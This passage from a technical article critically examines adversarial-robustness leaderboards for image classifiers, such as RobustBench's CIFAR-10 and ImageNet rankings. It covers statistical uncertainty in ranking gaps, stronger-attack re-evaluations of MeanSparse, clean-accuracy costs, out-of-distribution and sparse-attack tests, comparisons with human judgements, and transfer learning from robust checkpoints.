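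The 29 entries also represent far fewer than 29 independent attempts. They come from 13 sources, two of which, Singh and colleagues and the ARES study, together supplied ten models. Five of the first six entries are ARES networks or modifications and combinations of them. When Reznik and colleagues looked for models to compare with their four ARES networks, they had to exclude seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models in February 2025, because these were the same networks, smaller versions of them, or models built on the ARES checkpoints. The number of Swins or ConvNeXts near the top is therefore weak evidence about the architectures, since a single successful training recipe can account for several places.

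### Generated images in the CIFAR-10 ranking

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks, the extra-data column is easy to misread because it counts additional photographs and other kinds of extra data but not generated images. The first-place model, a WideResNet-94-16, is listed as using no extra data, although Bartoldson and colleagues trained it with 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. RobustBench mentions these images in a note under the title.

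Each of the first ten entries contains a network trained with 20 to 300 million generated images. The highest entry with neither extra data nor a note about generated images is a WideResNet-34-20 in 38th place, with 58.09%. A much smaller network, a PreActResNet-18, ranks one place higher, with 58.50%, after training with 100 million generated images. Someone who compared only the architecture column might conclude that small residual networks are as robust as large ones.

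The perturbation budget also varies slightly. Seven entries, including the original TRADES model, use 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. The effect is probably small, but it could change the order of neighbouring models whose scores differ by a few hundredths of a point.

### A lead of six images

A Swin-L that Xu and colleagues trained with *MIMIR* ranks first on the ImageNet list, with a robust accuracy of 59.68%. The Swin-L from the ARES study is second, with 59.56%. The test uses 5,000 images, so the first network classified six more images correctly under attack than the second (2,984 versus 2,978).

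A test set is only a sample of the pictures on which a network might have to work, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, it is:

```
SE = √( p · (1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.5968 · 0.4032 / 5000 ) ≈ 0.0069
```

The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. Roughly 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true value, so the true robust accuracy of the first network probably lies between 58.3% and 61.0%. The second network's range is almost the same.

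Comparing the two ranges exaggerates the uncertainty, however, because both networks were tested on the same images. If the sample happens to contain many easy pictures, both scores rise and the difference between them hardly changes. A paired comparison uses this. It ignores every image on which both networks succeed or both fail, and counts only the images on which they disagree. If b images are correct only for the first network and c only for the second, then:

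```
difference = (b − c) / n

SE of the difference = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n
```

This error shrinks as the networks disagree less often. The table shows how to interpret a lead of six images at different levels of disagreement. In the first row, the networks fail independently, as if they had been tested on separate images.

| Images on which only one network is correct | Split | Standard error | 95% margin |
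|---|---|---|---|
| 2,406 | 1,206 to 1,200 | 0.98 points | ±1.92 points |
| 1,000 | 503 to 497 | 0.63 points | ±1.24 points |
| 500 | 253 to 247 | 0.45 points | ±0.88 points |
| 200 | 103 to 97 | 0.28 points | ±0.55 points |

The actual lead is 0.12 points, or six images, which is far inside all these margins. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the two networks agreed on all the other 4,994 images. If neither network is better, the probability that six disagreements all favour the same one is about 3%. With seven disagreements favouring one network and one favouring the other, the probability of a split at least that uneven is already 7%. Two separately trained networks are very unlikely to agree so closely, so the order of the first two places is close to random.

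The ranking doesn't show how often two networks disagree, because only their totals are published. But the model zoo contains both checkpoints, so anyone with enough computing power can attack the same images and count the disagreements. If two neighbours in the ranking typically disagree on 500 images, a gap between them is unlikely to be sampling error only once it reaches about 0.9 points. Of the 28 gaps between neighbouring ImageNet entries, 16 are smaller than that. Fourth and fifth place differ by a single image, as do eighth and ninth.

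The ARES Swin-L is 21 points ahead of Microsoft's WideResNet-50-2, and no plausible sample of 5,000 images would reverse a gap that large. But sampling error accounts only for the choice of images. Retraining the same network with a different random seed would also change its score, and most entries come from a single training run.

### The same network on different images

Four ARES networks have scores from two tests, the 1,000 images of the original study and the 5,000 of RobustBench:

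| Network | ARES, 1,000 images | RobustBench, 5,000 images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 59.56% | 2.7 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 58.48% | 1.6 points |
| Swin-B | 57.3% | 56.16% | 1.1 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.8% | 55.82% | 1.0 points |

With only 1,000 images, the standard error for Swin-L is 1.5 points, more than twice that on RobustBench. Allowing for the error in both tests, a difference of 2.7 points is about 1.6 standard errors, which can easily happen by chance. Reznik and colleagues repeated the ARES tests of Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L on the same 1,000 images and confirmed the results, so a mistake in the original evaluation is unlikely.

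All four networks did better on the ARES images, which suggests that this sample is slightly easier. Swin-L's clean accuracy was also higher there, at 79.7% compared with 78.92% on RobustBench. The four differences are not independent evidence, though, because every network was tested on the same 1,000 images.

The four networks rank in the same order in both tests, but moving a score from one test to the other would be misleading. With its ARES score of 62.3%, Swin-L would lead the RobustBench list by 2.6 points, although the network would be the same.

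### When a stronger attack changes the ranking

For CIFAR-10, the RobustBench leaderboard shows two robust accuracies for every model, one from AutoAttack and the lowest known from any attack. The two are identical for most models. For eleven entries from three papers, the second is lower by at most 0.13 points because those papers also used MultiTargeted, another strong attack. AutoAttack therefore seems very reliable for adversarially trained conventional networks.

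It is less reliable for networks with an unusual component:

| Model on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Attack behind the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | Images made to fool the network it was built on |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with a substitute gradient |
| MeanSparse RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with a substitute gradient |
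| DenseNet-121 with k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD-CE and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

A neural ODE block replaces a fixed series of layers with a process that changes the features continuously. Adding one to a WideResNet-70-16 with 66.56% robust accuracy seemed to raise that accuracy by almost five points. But AutoAttack, together with images APGD generated on the original WideResNet, reduced the modified network's accuracy to 64.20%, lower than the original's.

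MeanSparse modifies an already robust network without further training. It adds an operator to the network's activation functions to remove small variations around the mean of each feature. The idea is that an attack relies on many small variations, while the network mainly needs the large ones to recognise the picture.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.50 and the operator replaces every value within 0.10 of the mean with 0.50. Values of 0.56 and 0.57 both become 0.50, so the slope there is zero and the attack receives no gradient through this feature. A larger change, to 0.61, would pass through in full. The network as a whole still has a gradient, because many other features lie outside the flat range. MeanSparse therefore doesn't clearly break the rule against zero gradients, although it removes some of the gradient information an attack needs.

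The re-evaluation ran both versions of APGD, the gradient attack in AutoAttack, with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). This technique, from Athalye and colleagues, substitutes a smooth function only when computing the gradient. In the example above, the simplest substitute would treat the operator as if it returned 0.56 unchanged, so the gradient could indicate that raising the value further might help.

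RobustBench does not name who ran this test. It attributes the lowest figure for another model, MixedNUTS, to the original evaluation, but has no such note for MeanSparse, so the lower MeanSparse figures probably came from someone other than its developers. The leaderboard also warns that AutoAttack may be unreliable for the neural ODE and the DenseNet, but it has no such warning for either MeanSparse network, so AutoAttack may also be unreliable for entries without a warning.

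The same reversal occurred on every track with MeanSparse models. The table compares five of them with the networks they were built on.

| Track and network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, first figure | With MeanSparse, current figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2, WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
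| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet ℓ∞, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

All five networks first seemed to gain between 1.0 and 2.6 points, but they now score between 0.4 and 2.1 points lower than the originals. APGD with BPDA is listed as the reason for the lower scores on the RobustBench leaderboards for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10 in ℓ2 and for ImageNet, the model list shows only the lower scores, but the same attack is the likely cause.

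These results remove the evidence that MeanSparse improves robustness. They are weaker evidence that it reduces robustness, because four of the five differences are below 0.7 points and the modified networks faced an additional attack. A ranking based on AutoAttack alone would have put a MeanSparse model first on all four tracks.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robustness rankings leave out how much accuracy a network has lost on unmodified images. RobustBench gives clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, but usually not the clean accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added this comparison for 186 RobustBench entries, using published results for ordinary networks:

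```
gap = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of an ordinary model
```

A negative gap means that the robust model is less accurate than the ordinary model it is compared with. The size of the gap depends on which ordinary model is used. On ImageNet, entries average 17.88 points below the best ordinary model, which has an accuracy of 91.0%, but the models also differ in architecture, size and training data. Comparing each entry with an ordinary model of the same architecture reduces the average gap to 8.52 points.

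Many architectures have no published result for ordinary training, so Bunzel often used a related one as a proxy. The table shows the average gap for all matched models and for those with direct matches only.

| Track | Models | All matches | Direct matches only | Number of direct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −7.59 points | −7.92 points | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −3.50 points | −4.04 points | 9 |
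| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −17.47 points | −13.96 points | 10 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −8.52 points | −8.52 points | 30 |

In total, 94 models have a proxy, 90 have a direct match, and two have neither. Some of the proxies are poor. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel uses the 95.34% accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8 as the proxy for WideResNet-70-16. WideResNet-28-10 has a direct match at 96.0%, so this choice implies that the largest of these networks is the least accurate after ordinary training. It makes the accuracy lost to robustness look too small for WideResNet-70-16. In the ℓ2 track, one such network appears to be 0.40 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, while every network with a direct match is at least 0.84 points less accurate than its own.

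The CIFAR-100 average seems to contain a more serious error. Bunzel reports that a MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%. That is the figure for CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with a tenth as many classes. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average for direct matches, −13.96 points, is therefore more trustworthy than −17.47, though it is based on only ten models.

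One of the 30 supposedly robust ImageNet models appears to be the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 that Croce and colleagues list for reference. The average clean accuracy in *VanillaBench*, 73.12%, matches their list only if this network is included. Its inclusion would also explain the only positive gap on ImageNet, 0.39 points, as the difference between two ordinarily trained ResNet-50s. Excluding it widens the average gap from 8.5 to 8.8 points. All 30 entries count as direct matches, although six have a convolutional stem, one is a redesigned WideResNet and one is a mixture of two networks.

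Contrary to Bunzel's claim, even perfectly matched architectures would not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the training recipes differ in other ways. The leading robust CIFAR-10 models were trained on millions of generated images, while their ordinary counterparts were not. Bunzel took some of the ordinary ImageNet results from a software library, using its original weights rather than newer, better-trained ones. Both differences probably make the gap between robust and ordinary models smaller than it would be if they were equally well trained.

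The recipe also affects how much accuracy a robust network loses. The ImageNet list contains three robust versions of ResNet-50, which can be compared with the ordinary one at 76.52%:

| Source of the robust ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Loss in clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's collection | 64.02% | 12.5 points | 34.96% |
| MadryLab's library | 62.56% | 14.0 points | 29.22% |
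| *Fast is better than free* | 55.62% | 20.9 points | 26.24% |

The network that lost the least clean accuracy is also the most robust. A large loss can therefore come partly from a training recipe that uses less compute or is less suitable, and not only from greater robustness.

According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 60.25% for those published in 2020 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The rise cannot be attributed to better adversarial training alone, because the architectures also changed. All four models from 2020 are ResNets or WideResNets, whereas five of the six from 2024 use Swin or ConvNeXt.

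*VanillaBench* still uses the first robust accuracies reported for MeanSparse, including 75.28% for CIFAR-10 and 62.12% for ImageNet, and names a MeanSparse network as the most robust on each of the four tracks. With the current figures, no MeanSparse network would be the most robust on any track. The clean-accuracy gaps would hardly change, because the re-evaluation changed only the robust accuracies.

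Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The ranking is incomplete even for that year because it lacks Wang and colleagues' ViT-g/14, which has a much higher reported robust accuracy on ImageNet than the top-ranked model.

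## What else has been measured across many published models

Anyone can retest published robust models on other images, with other attacks, or by comparing their answers with people's. An AutoAttack ranking is more useful if the order stays the same in these tests. The order mostly stays the same for new images and closely related attacks, but it poorly predicts how models rank against different kinds of attack or how often their answers match people's.

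### New pictures, same attack

RobustBench attacks test images from the same datasets as the training images. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept the attack budgets but used different images. They tested 706 robust models, including 187 from RobustBench and other published work and 519 that they trained themselves.

Li and colleagues tested each model on 79 altered test sets. Four contain pictures from other sources with the same classes, and the other 75 apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. The final score gives equal weight to the average over the four sets and the average over the 75. Running AutoAttack 80 times per model would take too long, so they used a faster attack with similar results. It gives 70.7% for the WRN-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained on generated images, compared with 70.69% from AutoAttack.

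Changing the images lowered robust accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 attacks and 27 for ImageNet models. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models. Unseen attacks are six attacks not used in training, applied to ordinary test images. The last column ranks the models by the average of the previous two scores.

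| Network and training method | Ordinary test | Altered pictures | Unseen attacks | Rank, ordinary test | Rank, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, generated images | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| WRN-70-16 with ResNet-152, adaptive smoothing | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |
| WRN-28-10, HAT | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
| WRN-28-10, weight perturbation | 60.1% | 38.2% | 31.3% | 26 | 27 |
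| WRN-34-20, hypersphere embedding | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| WRN-34-20, early stopping | 53.5% | 32.0% | 27.8% | 72 | 89 |
| PreActResNet-18, fast training | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 111 | 112 |

Nine of the ten most robust models in the ordinary test are also among the top ten after both changes. The other model in that top ten is the network with hypersphere embedding, which rises from 70th to third. Its score on altered pictures is unremarkable, so the rise comes entirely from its performance against unseen attacks.

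For most of the altered test sets, a straight line predicts a model's robust accuracy very well from its robust accuracy on the ordinary test set. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is above 0.9. It is lower for noise, fog, contrast changes and some of the natural image sets, and for these the correlation weakens further when Li and colleagues leave out the weaker models. The overall correlation therefore partly reflects the difference between good and bad models, and is less useful for choosing between two good ones.

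The two WRN-28-10s in the table show how much two networks with the same architecture can differ. The one trained with HAT, a method meant to preserve clean accuracy, is 0.8 points ahead on unaltered pictures but 3.1 points behind on altered ones. Gaussian noise alone lowers its robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with an average of 9 for all models. Li and colleagues saw similar but smaller drops in the XCiTs of Debenedetti and colleagues and in some networks trained with heavy augmentation, though they don't explain the pattern.

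Li and colleagues also conclude that progress on the ordinary test brings diminishing returns, because the most robust models lose the most points. Across both changes, the first model in the table loses 30.6 points and the last loses 18.3, but they keep similar shares of their ordinary robust accuracy (57% and 58%).

The fitted lines also allow a forecast. If a model were perfectly robust in the ordinary test, its robust accuracy on altered pictures would be:

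```
forecast = slope · 100 + intercept
```

This gives 66% for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models and 43% for ImageNet models. For fog on ImageNet the slope is only about 0.1, so ten more points in the ordinary test would add about one point in fog. These forecasts extend the lines far beyond the data. Even the most robust ImageNet models on RobustBench score only about 60%, and the relationship may not stay linear over the remaining 40 points. The slopes are better evidence because they describe existing models.

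### Attacks of another kind

Of the six unseen attacks, one limits the change in the training norm but with a larger budget, and another limits it in a different norm. PPGD and LPA instead limit the change with a learned measure of how different two pictures look. StAdv shifts parts of the picture slightly, and ReColor changes its colours.

Robustness to the training attack predicts robustness to the two norm-bounded attacks fairly well, with R² above 0.7 in every group of models. It also predicts robustness to ReColor. For CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, R² is close to zero for LPA and StAdv, so a model's place in the ordinary ranking barely predicts its robustness to either.

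The close agreement between norms seems to contradict the comparison of 20 architectures by Liu, Tang and colleagues, in which the ranking changed with the norm. Two differences between the studies could explain this. First, Liu, Tang and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, while Li and colleagues used a much milder 0.5 for the ℓ∞ models. Second, Liu, Tang and colleagues trained every architecture with the same recipe, while a large collection contains recipes that vary widely in quality. Because a better recipe can raise robustness in both norms, this variation would produce a strong overall correlation even if transformers and convolutional networks ranked differently under each norm.

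The two WRN-34-20s in the table have almost the same ordinary robust accuracy, but the one trained with hypersphere embedding is 18 points more robust to unseen attacks. Hypersphere embedding rescales the network's features and weights to a fixed length. The advantage could be real, or some of the unseen attacks could work badly on a network with such an unusual output. Earlier cases of gradient masking looked similar until someone tried a better attack, so this model's third-place ranking, which is based on fixed attacks, needs an independent check.

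Training against other kinds of attack changes the scores much more than moving up the ordinary ranking does. A ResNet-18 with plain ℓ∞ adversarial training has 49.4% robust accuracy in the ordinary test and averages 19.1% against the four attacks without a norm limit. A ResNet-50 trained against perceptual attacks, with an extra penalty for unforeseen ones, has 29.4% in the ordinary test but averages 55.0% against those four. The comparison favors the ResNet-50 because some of the four closely resemble the attack it was trained against.

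A model can do well on corrupted images and still have little adversarial robustness. CARD-Deck, which was then first in a RobustBench ranking for common corruptions, correctly classified 96.5% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images, but only 1.0% under the ordinary ℓ∞ attack and none under the unseen attacks.

### Separating size and architecture from the general trend

A model with a high score on altered pictures may simply be a robust model in general. To remove this effect, Li and colleagues compare each model with the fitted line:

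```
effective robustness = measured robust accuracy − robust accuracy predicted by the line
```

If a model reaches 38% where the line predicts 35%, its effective robustness is 3 points. ViT had the highest effective robustness of the architectures that Li and colleagues tested, which fits the results of Singh and colleagues for norms not used in training. A high value means only that a network loses less than expected, so the network can still be less robust than others in absolute terms.

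Larger networks had higher effective robustness on altered pictures but much lower effective robustness to unseen attacks. Two WideResNets trained on generated images by Wang and colleagues illustrate this:

| Network | Ordinary test | Altered pictures | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 67.3% | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| WRN-70-16 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| Difference | 3.4 points | 2.1 points | 0.6 points |

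The larger network kept most of its lead when the images changed, but almost none of it when the attack changed. Extra training data helped in both cases, and real photographs had a clear advantage over generated ones only in effective robustness to unseen attacks.

### Random changes instead of the worst one

Adversarial robustness concerns the worst change within the budget. Some applications may only need errors to be rare when the changes are random. The probabilistic robustness of a network f on an image x with the label y is the chance that its answer stays correct:

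```
PR(x, ε) = P( f(x + δ) = y ),    δ drawn at random with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
```

If a network correctly classifies 990 of 1,000 randomly changed copies of a picture, its estimated probabilistic robustness on that picture is 99%. But the picture counts as a failure in a test of adversarial robustness, because the network misclassifies some copies within the budget.

The two measures can differ widely because random changes mostly cancel out. For example, a linear classifier might add up the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. The worst perturbation moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction. If each value instead moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, the typical change in the total is √(3 · 3072) = 96 times smaller. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows why a network with no adversarial robustness can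 still withstand noise.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods for both kinds of robustness. They trained 229 models themselves rather than reusing published checkpoints, with 13 methods, ten architectures and seven datasets. The architectures include VGG-19, ResNets, a WideResNet and several ViTs. Some of the methods use adversarial training. Others train on random perturbations and minimise, for example, the average loss over all of them or over only the most harmful ones.

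In most cases, adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than the methods designed for that purpose, with little or no extra overhead. This is partly because, if no change within the budget can fool the network on a picture, no random change within it can either. The reverse does not hold, and the methods designed for random changes gave less adversarial robustness. But they kept higher clean accuracy, and their results on training images carried over better to new images. A hybrid method, which searches for attacked images surrounded by as many other misclassified images as possible, combined the advantages of both but took longer to train.

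A high adversarial ranking is therefore a reasonable sign that a model resists random noise within the same budget, but not that it resists the stronger noise in corruption tests, where the HAT model lost much of its robustness.

### Changes to only a few colour values

A sparse attack can change a few colour values by any amount but leaves the rest unchanged. Its size is the number of changed values, often called the ℓ0 norm. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that tries to change as few values as possible. They tested it on 22 models, 18 in the main experiments and four in an appendix. They aimed to compare attacks, but their results also allow some comparisons between models.

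On CIFAR-10, the norm used in training makes a large difference. The table gives the share of pictures each network still classifies correctly when the attack may change 24 or 50 of the 3,072 colour values, and the median number of changes needed to cause a misclassification.

| Network trained against | 24 values | 50 values | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks (Carmon and colleagues) | 23.5% | 4.6% | 11 |
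| ℓ2 attacks (Augustin and colleagues) | 25.4% | 2.5% | 15 |
| ℓ1 attacks (Croce and Hein) | 61.4% | 27.0% | 32 |
| ℓ1 attacks (Jiang and colleagues) | 44.6% | 17.1% | 20 |

Both networks trained against ℓ1 attacks do far better than the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 networks, whose order reverses between 24 and 50 changed values. The ℓ1 result is plausible, since an ℓ1 budget also allows large changes to a few values. The networks differ in more than the training norm, so the exact gaps don't measure its effect.

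On ImageNet, even the choice of summary can reverse the order:

| Network | Correct with 24 changed values | Median changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 17.4% | 5 |
| MadryLab's robust ResNet-50 | 23.1% | 3 |
| XCiT of Debenedetti and colleagues | 49.3% | 23 |

The robust ResNet-50 has the lowest median of the three networks, but it beats the ordinary ResNet-18 on the share of correct pictures. The median is misleading because Cinà and colleagues count a picture that the network already misclassifies as needing zero changes. On the full test set, the robust ResNet-50 misclassifies about 37% of pictures without an attack. Its median over all pictures therefore falls only about a fifth of the way up the list of pictures it gets right, ranked by the number of changes needed. Part of its low median comes from a loss of clean accuracy, which is unrelated to sparse attacks.

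The strength of the attack changes the figures more than the ranking of the networks. With an older, fast attack, the median was 12 for the ordinary ResNet-18, 9 for the robust ResNet-50 and 58 for the XCiT. The new attack lowered the XCiT's median to 23, but the ranking of the three networks stayed the same.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) limits the total change in the ℓ1 norm and also caps how much any single value may change. It found that attacks on ordinary networks hardly need large changes to single values. With caps of 32/255 or less, they kept a median of 97% of their success. Results varied more among robust networks. On an XCiT trained against ℓ∞ attacks, one attack lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. This makes sense because such training protects against small changes to many values, leaving large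 changes to a few as the main weakness.

Another attack on the ImageNet version of the XCiT did not fit this explanation, because it succeeded just as often with a cap of 4/255. However, it fooled the network on only 44 of 731 pictures (6%), so its result is weak evidence either way.

### Comparing robust networks with people

Reznik and colleagues compared their four ARES networks with human observers. They generated pictures on which two of the networks disagree, since people and networks agree on most ordinary photographs, which would make those a weak test.

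For each picture, the researchers chose two networks and gave each a different target class from a list of eight, which included lion, golden retriever and race car. BigGAN, a program that turns a list of numbers into a picture, produced candidates. A search then adjusted those numbers to lower the following loss, where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities from the two networks and A and B are their target classes:

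```
L(x) = − log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)
```

The loss is low only if the first network is confident that the picture shows one class, such as a lion, and the second is confident that it shows another, such as a golden retriever. The four networks form six pairs, and the eight classes form 56 ordered pairs. For each combination of network pair and class pair, the researchers ran the search at least eight times and kept the three pictures with the clearest disagreement, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures.

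Sixty participants each judged 168 of the pictures, so every picture received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two class names and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. In 85.0% to 86.8% of cases, a participant's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people who judged the same picture.

On the pictures built against them, the networks did no better than a coin toss:

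| Network | Agreement with participants |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

The average over the four networks had to be about 50%, because the pictures were selected so that the two networks being compared always favoured opposite answers, and every human choice therefore agreed with one and contradicted the other. The selection did not force the four scores to be so close together, and that is the main finding. If one network had drawn its boundaries between classes where people draw them, it would have matched most human choices in its comparisons, and the others would have matched fewer. In a simulation of this case by Reznik and colleagues, such a network reached 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four came near that. Even on pictures where all ten participants gave the same answer, the networks' agreement with them ranged from 45.3%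 to 54.5%.

Each of the four networks did better on pictures built against the other three, with 64.6% to 72.0% agreement. Much of the disagreement is therefore specific to the networks that a picture was built to separate. To see whether the rest was peculiar to these four, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more robust ImageNet models from RobustBench on all the pictures. On average, these models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Two of the models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so the models do not all classify the pictures in the same non-human way.

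These percentages describe generated pictures from eight classes, selected as the most extreme results of a search for disagreement, not ordinary photographs. The pictures differ from real photographs by far more than the small changes under which adversarial training keeps a network's answer stable, so the experiment does not show a failure of robustness in the usual sense. It does show that keeping answers stable near real photographs does little to determine where the boundaries lie elsewhere.

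Among the 17 models, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with size, clean accuracy or robust accuracy. With 17 independent models, a rank correlation would have to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

### Calibration and attack transfer

In the paper that introduced RobustBench, Croce and colleagues used the collected models to study other properties, including calibration, fairness, the leakage of private information and the smoothness of the network's response to small changes in its input. A network is well calibrated if, for example, its predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A collection makes such surveys easy, but they are not controlled experiments. If the more robust models are better calibrated, the cause may be their robustness, loss function, size or extra training data.

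Croce and colleagues also examined attack transfer, where an image made to fool one model also fools another. Images made to fool robust networks transferred poorly to networks without adversarial training. An ordinary network may therefore keep much of its accuracy on such images, although a direct attack would reduce it to about zero. A transfer test gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and how tight the bound is depends on which network was used to make the images.

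Attacks can transfer very well between closely related networks, as they did from a WideResNet-70-16 to the version with an added neural ODE block. The pictures made by Reznik and colleagues are not norm-bounded attacks, but they also affected the networks they were built against more strongly than unrelated ones.

### Why related checkpoints count for less

Surveys of many models usually treat each checkpoint as independent evidence. But if one checkpoint started from another's weights, the two have learned many of the same features and tend to fail on the same images, so they are only partly independent. Sharing a training method has a similar effect. If HAT's weakness to noise comes from the method, five networks trained with HAT would probably all show it, and a survey might count one flaw five times.

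A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of the loss. Suppose that n models come in groups of m, and that the results within a group have a correlation of ρ. For estimating an average, they are worth about as much as this number of independent models:

```
n_eff = n / ( 1 + (m − 1) · ρ )
```

With 20 models in four groups of five and a within-group correlation of 0.8, n_eff is 20 / 4.2, or just under five, so the 20 models provide about as much information as five independent ones.

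Reznik and colleagues left out close relatives of their four networks, but the 17 additional models are still related to one another. They come from eight sources, and Singh and colleagues made six of the models, using one recipe for ConvNeXts and ViTs of different sizes. The finding of no correlation between robustness and human agreement is therefore based on fewer than 17 independent cases. The same caution applies to the 706 models of Li and colleagues, because one team trained almost three quarters of them.

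Six networks trained with the same recipe are poor evidence about robust models in general, but good evidence about the effect of size or architecture under that recipe. For example, the larger of the two WideResNets trained on generated images loses most of its lead under unseen attacks. Because the two share a training method, this result is easier to attribute to size than a gap between two unrelated entries would be.

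## Fine-tuning published robust models for new tasks

Few people need a classifier for exactly the thousand classes of ImageNet, so most people who download a checkpoint use it for transfer learning. They replace the last layer with one for their own classes and train on their own images. They can train only the new layer and freeze the rest of the network, or update all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning.

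Fine-tuning a robust checkpoint could help in two independent ways. It might give higher clean accuracy on the new task than fine-tuning an ordinary checkpoint, or it might make the new classifier robust without more adversarial training.

### Clean accuracy on twelve datasets

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues ran the broadest test of clean accuracy in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, using the networks now in Microsoft's collection. They trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and two wider ResNet-50s on ImageNet, both in the ordinary way and against ℓ2 attacks with budgets from 0.01 to 5. They then transferred each network to 12 datasets of 2,040 to 75,750 training pictures each, using only unmodified pictures to train on the new tasks.

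The table shows clean accuracy for ResNet-50. The fourth column gives the best result from any robust checkpoint, with its ε in brackets.

| Dataset | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, ε = 3 | Frozen, best ε | Full, ordinary | Full, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% | 94.77% (3) | 97.20% | 98.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 79.43% | 79.43% (3) | 85.02% | 87.26% |
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 39.32% | 41.83% (1) | 85.62% | 83.66% |
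| Caltech-101 | 88.95% | 87.43% | 91.07% (1) | 93.42% | 91.79% |
| Cars | 44.52% | 40.34% | 47.28% (0.5) | 90.97% | 89.85% |
| Birdsnap | 48.35% | 37.10% | 49.19% (0.1) | 73.38% | 71.71% |
| Flowers | 91.28% | 86.49% | 91.26% (0.1) | 96.65% | 94.62% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21% | 75.42% | 82.51% (0.05) | 84.19% | 80.15% |
| Food | 65.49% | 58.90% | 65.95% (0.05) | 87.57% | 86.97% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 82.54% | 91.27% (0.03) | 93.49% | 89.41% |
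| Textures | 68.14% | 59.59% | 70.21% (0.01) | 75.09% | 70.00% |
| SUN397 | 54.69% | 49.30% | 54.82% (0.01) | 62.24% | 59.27% |

With frozen weights, the checkpoint trained at ε = 3 is far better than the standard checkpoint on the two CIFAR datasets, slightly better on Aircraft and worse on the other nine. Full fine-tuning reduces the CIFAR gains to one or two points, and the robust checkpoint is worse on every other dataset. Checkpoints trained against ℓ∞ attacks show a similar pattern on CIFAR. Adversarial training at ε = 4/255 raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a frozen ResNet-50 from 78.16% to 93.35%.

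The paper's headline result is more favourable because it uses the best network and the best ε for each dataset. By this measure, robust checkpoints outperform ordinary ones on 11 of 12 datasets with frozen weights and on 10 of 12 with full fine-tuning. But this compares the best of many robust checkpoints with a single ordinary one per architecture, so chance alone would favour the robust checkpoints. For a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50, the best robust checkpoint is never more than 1.1 points ahead outside CIFAR, and it is behind on four datasets.

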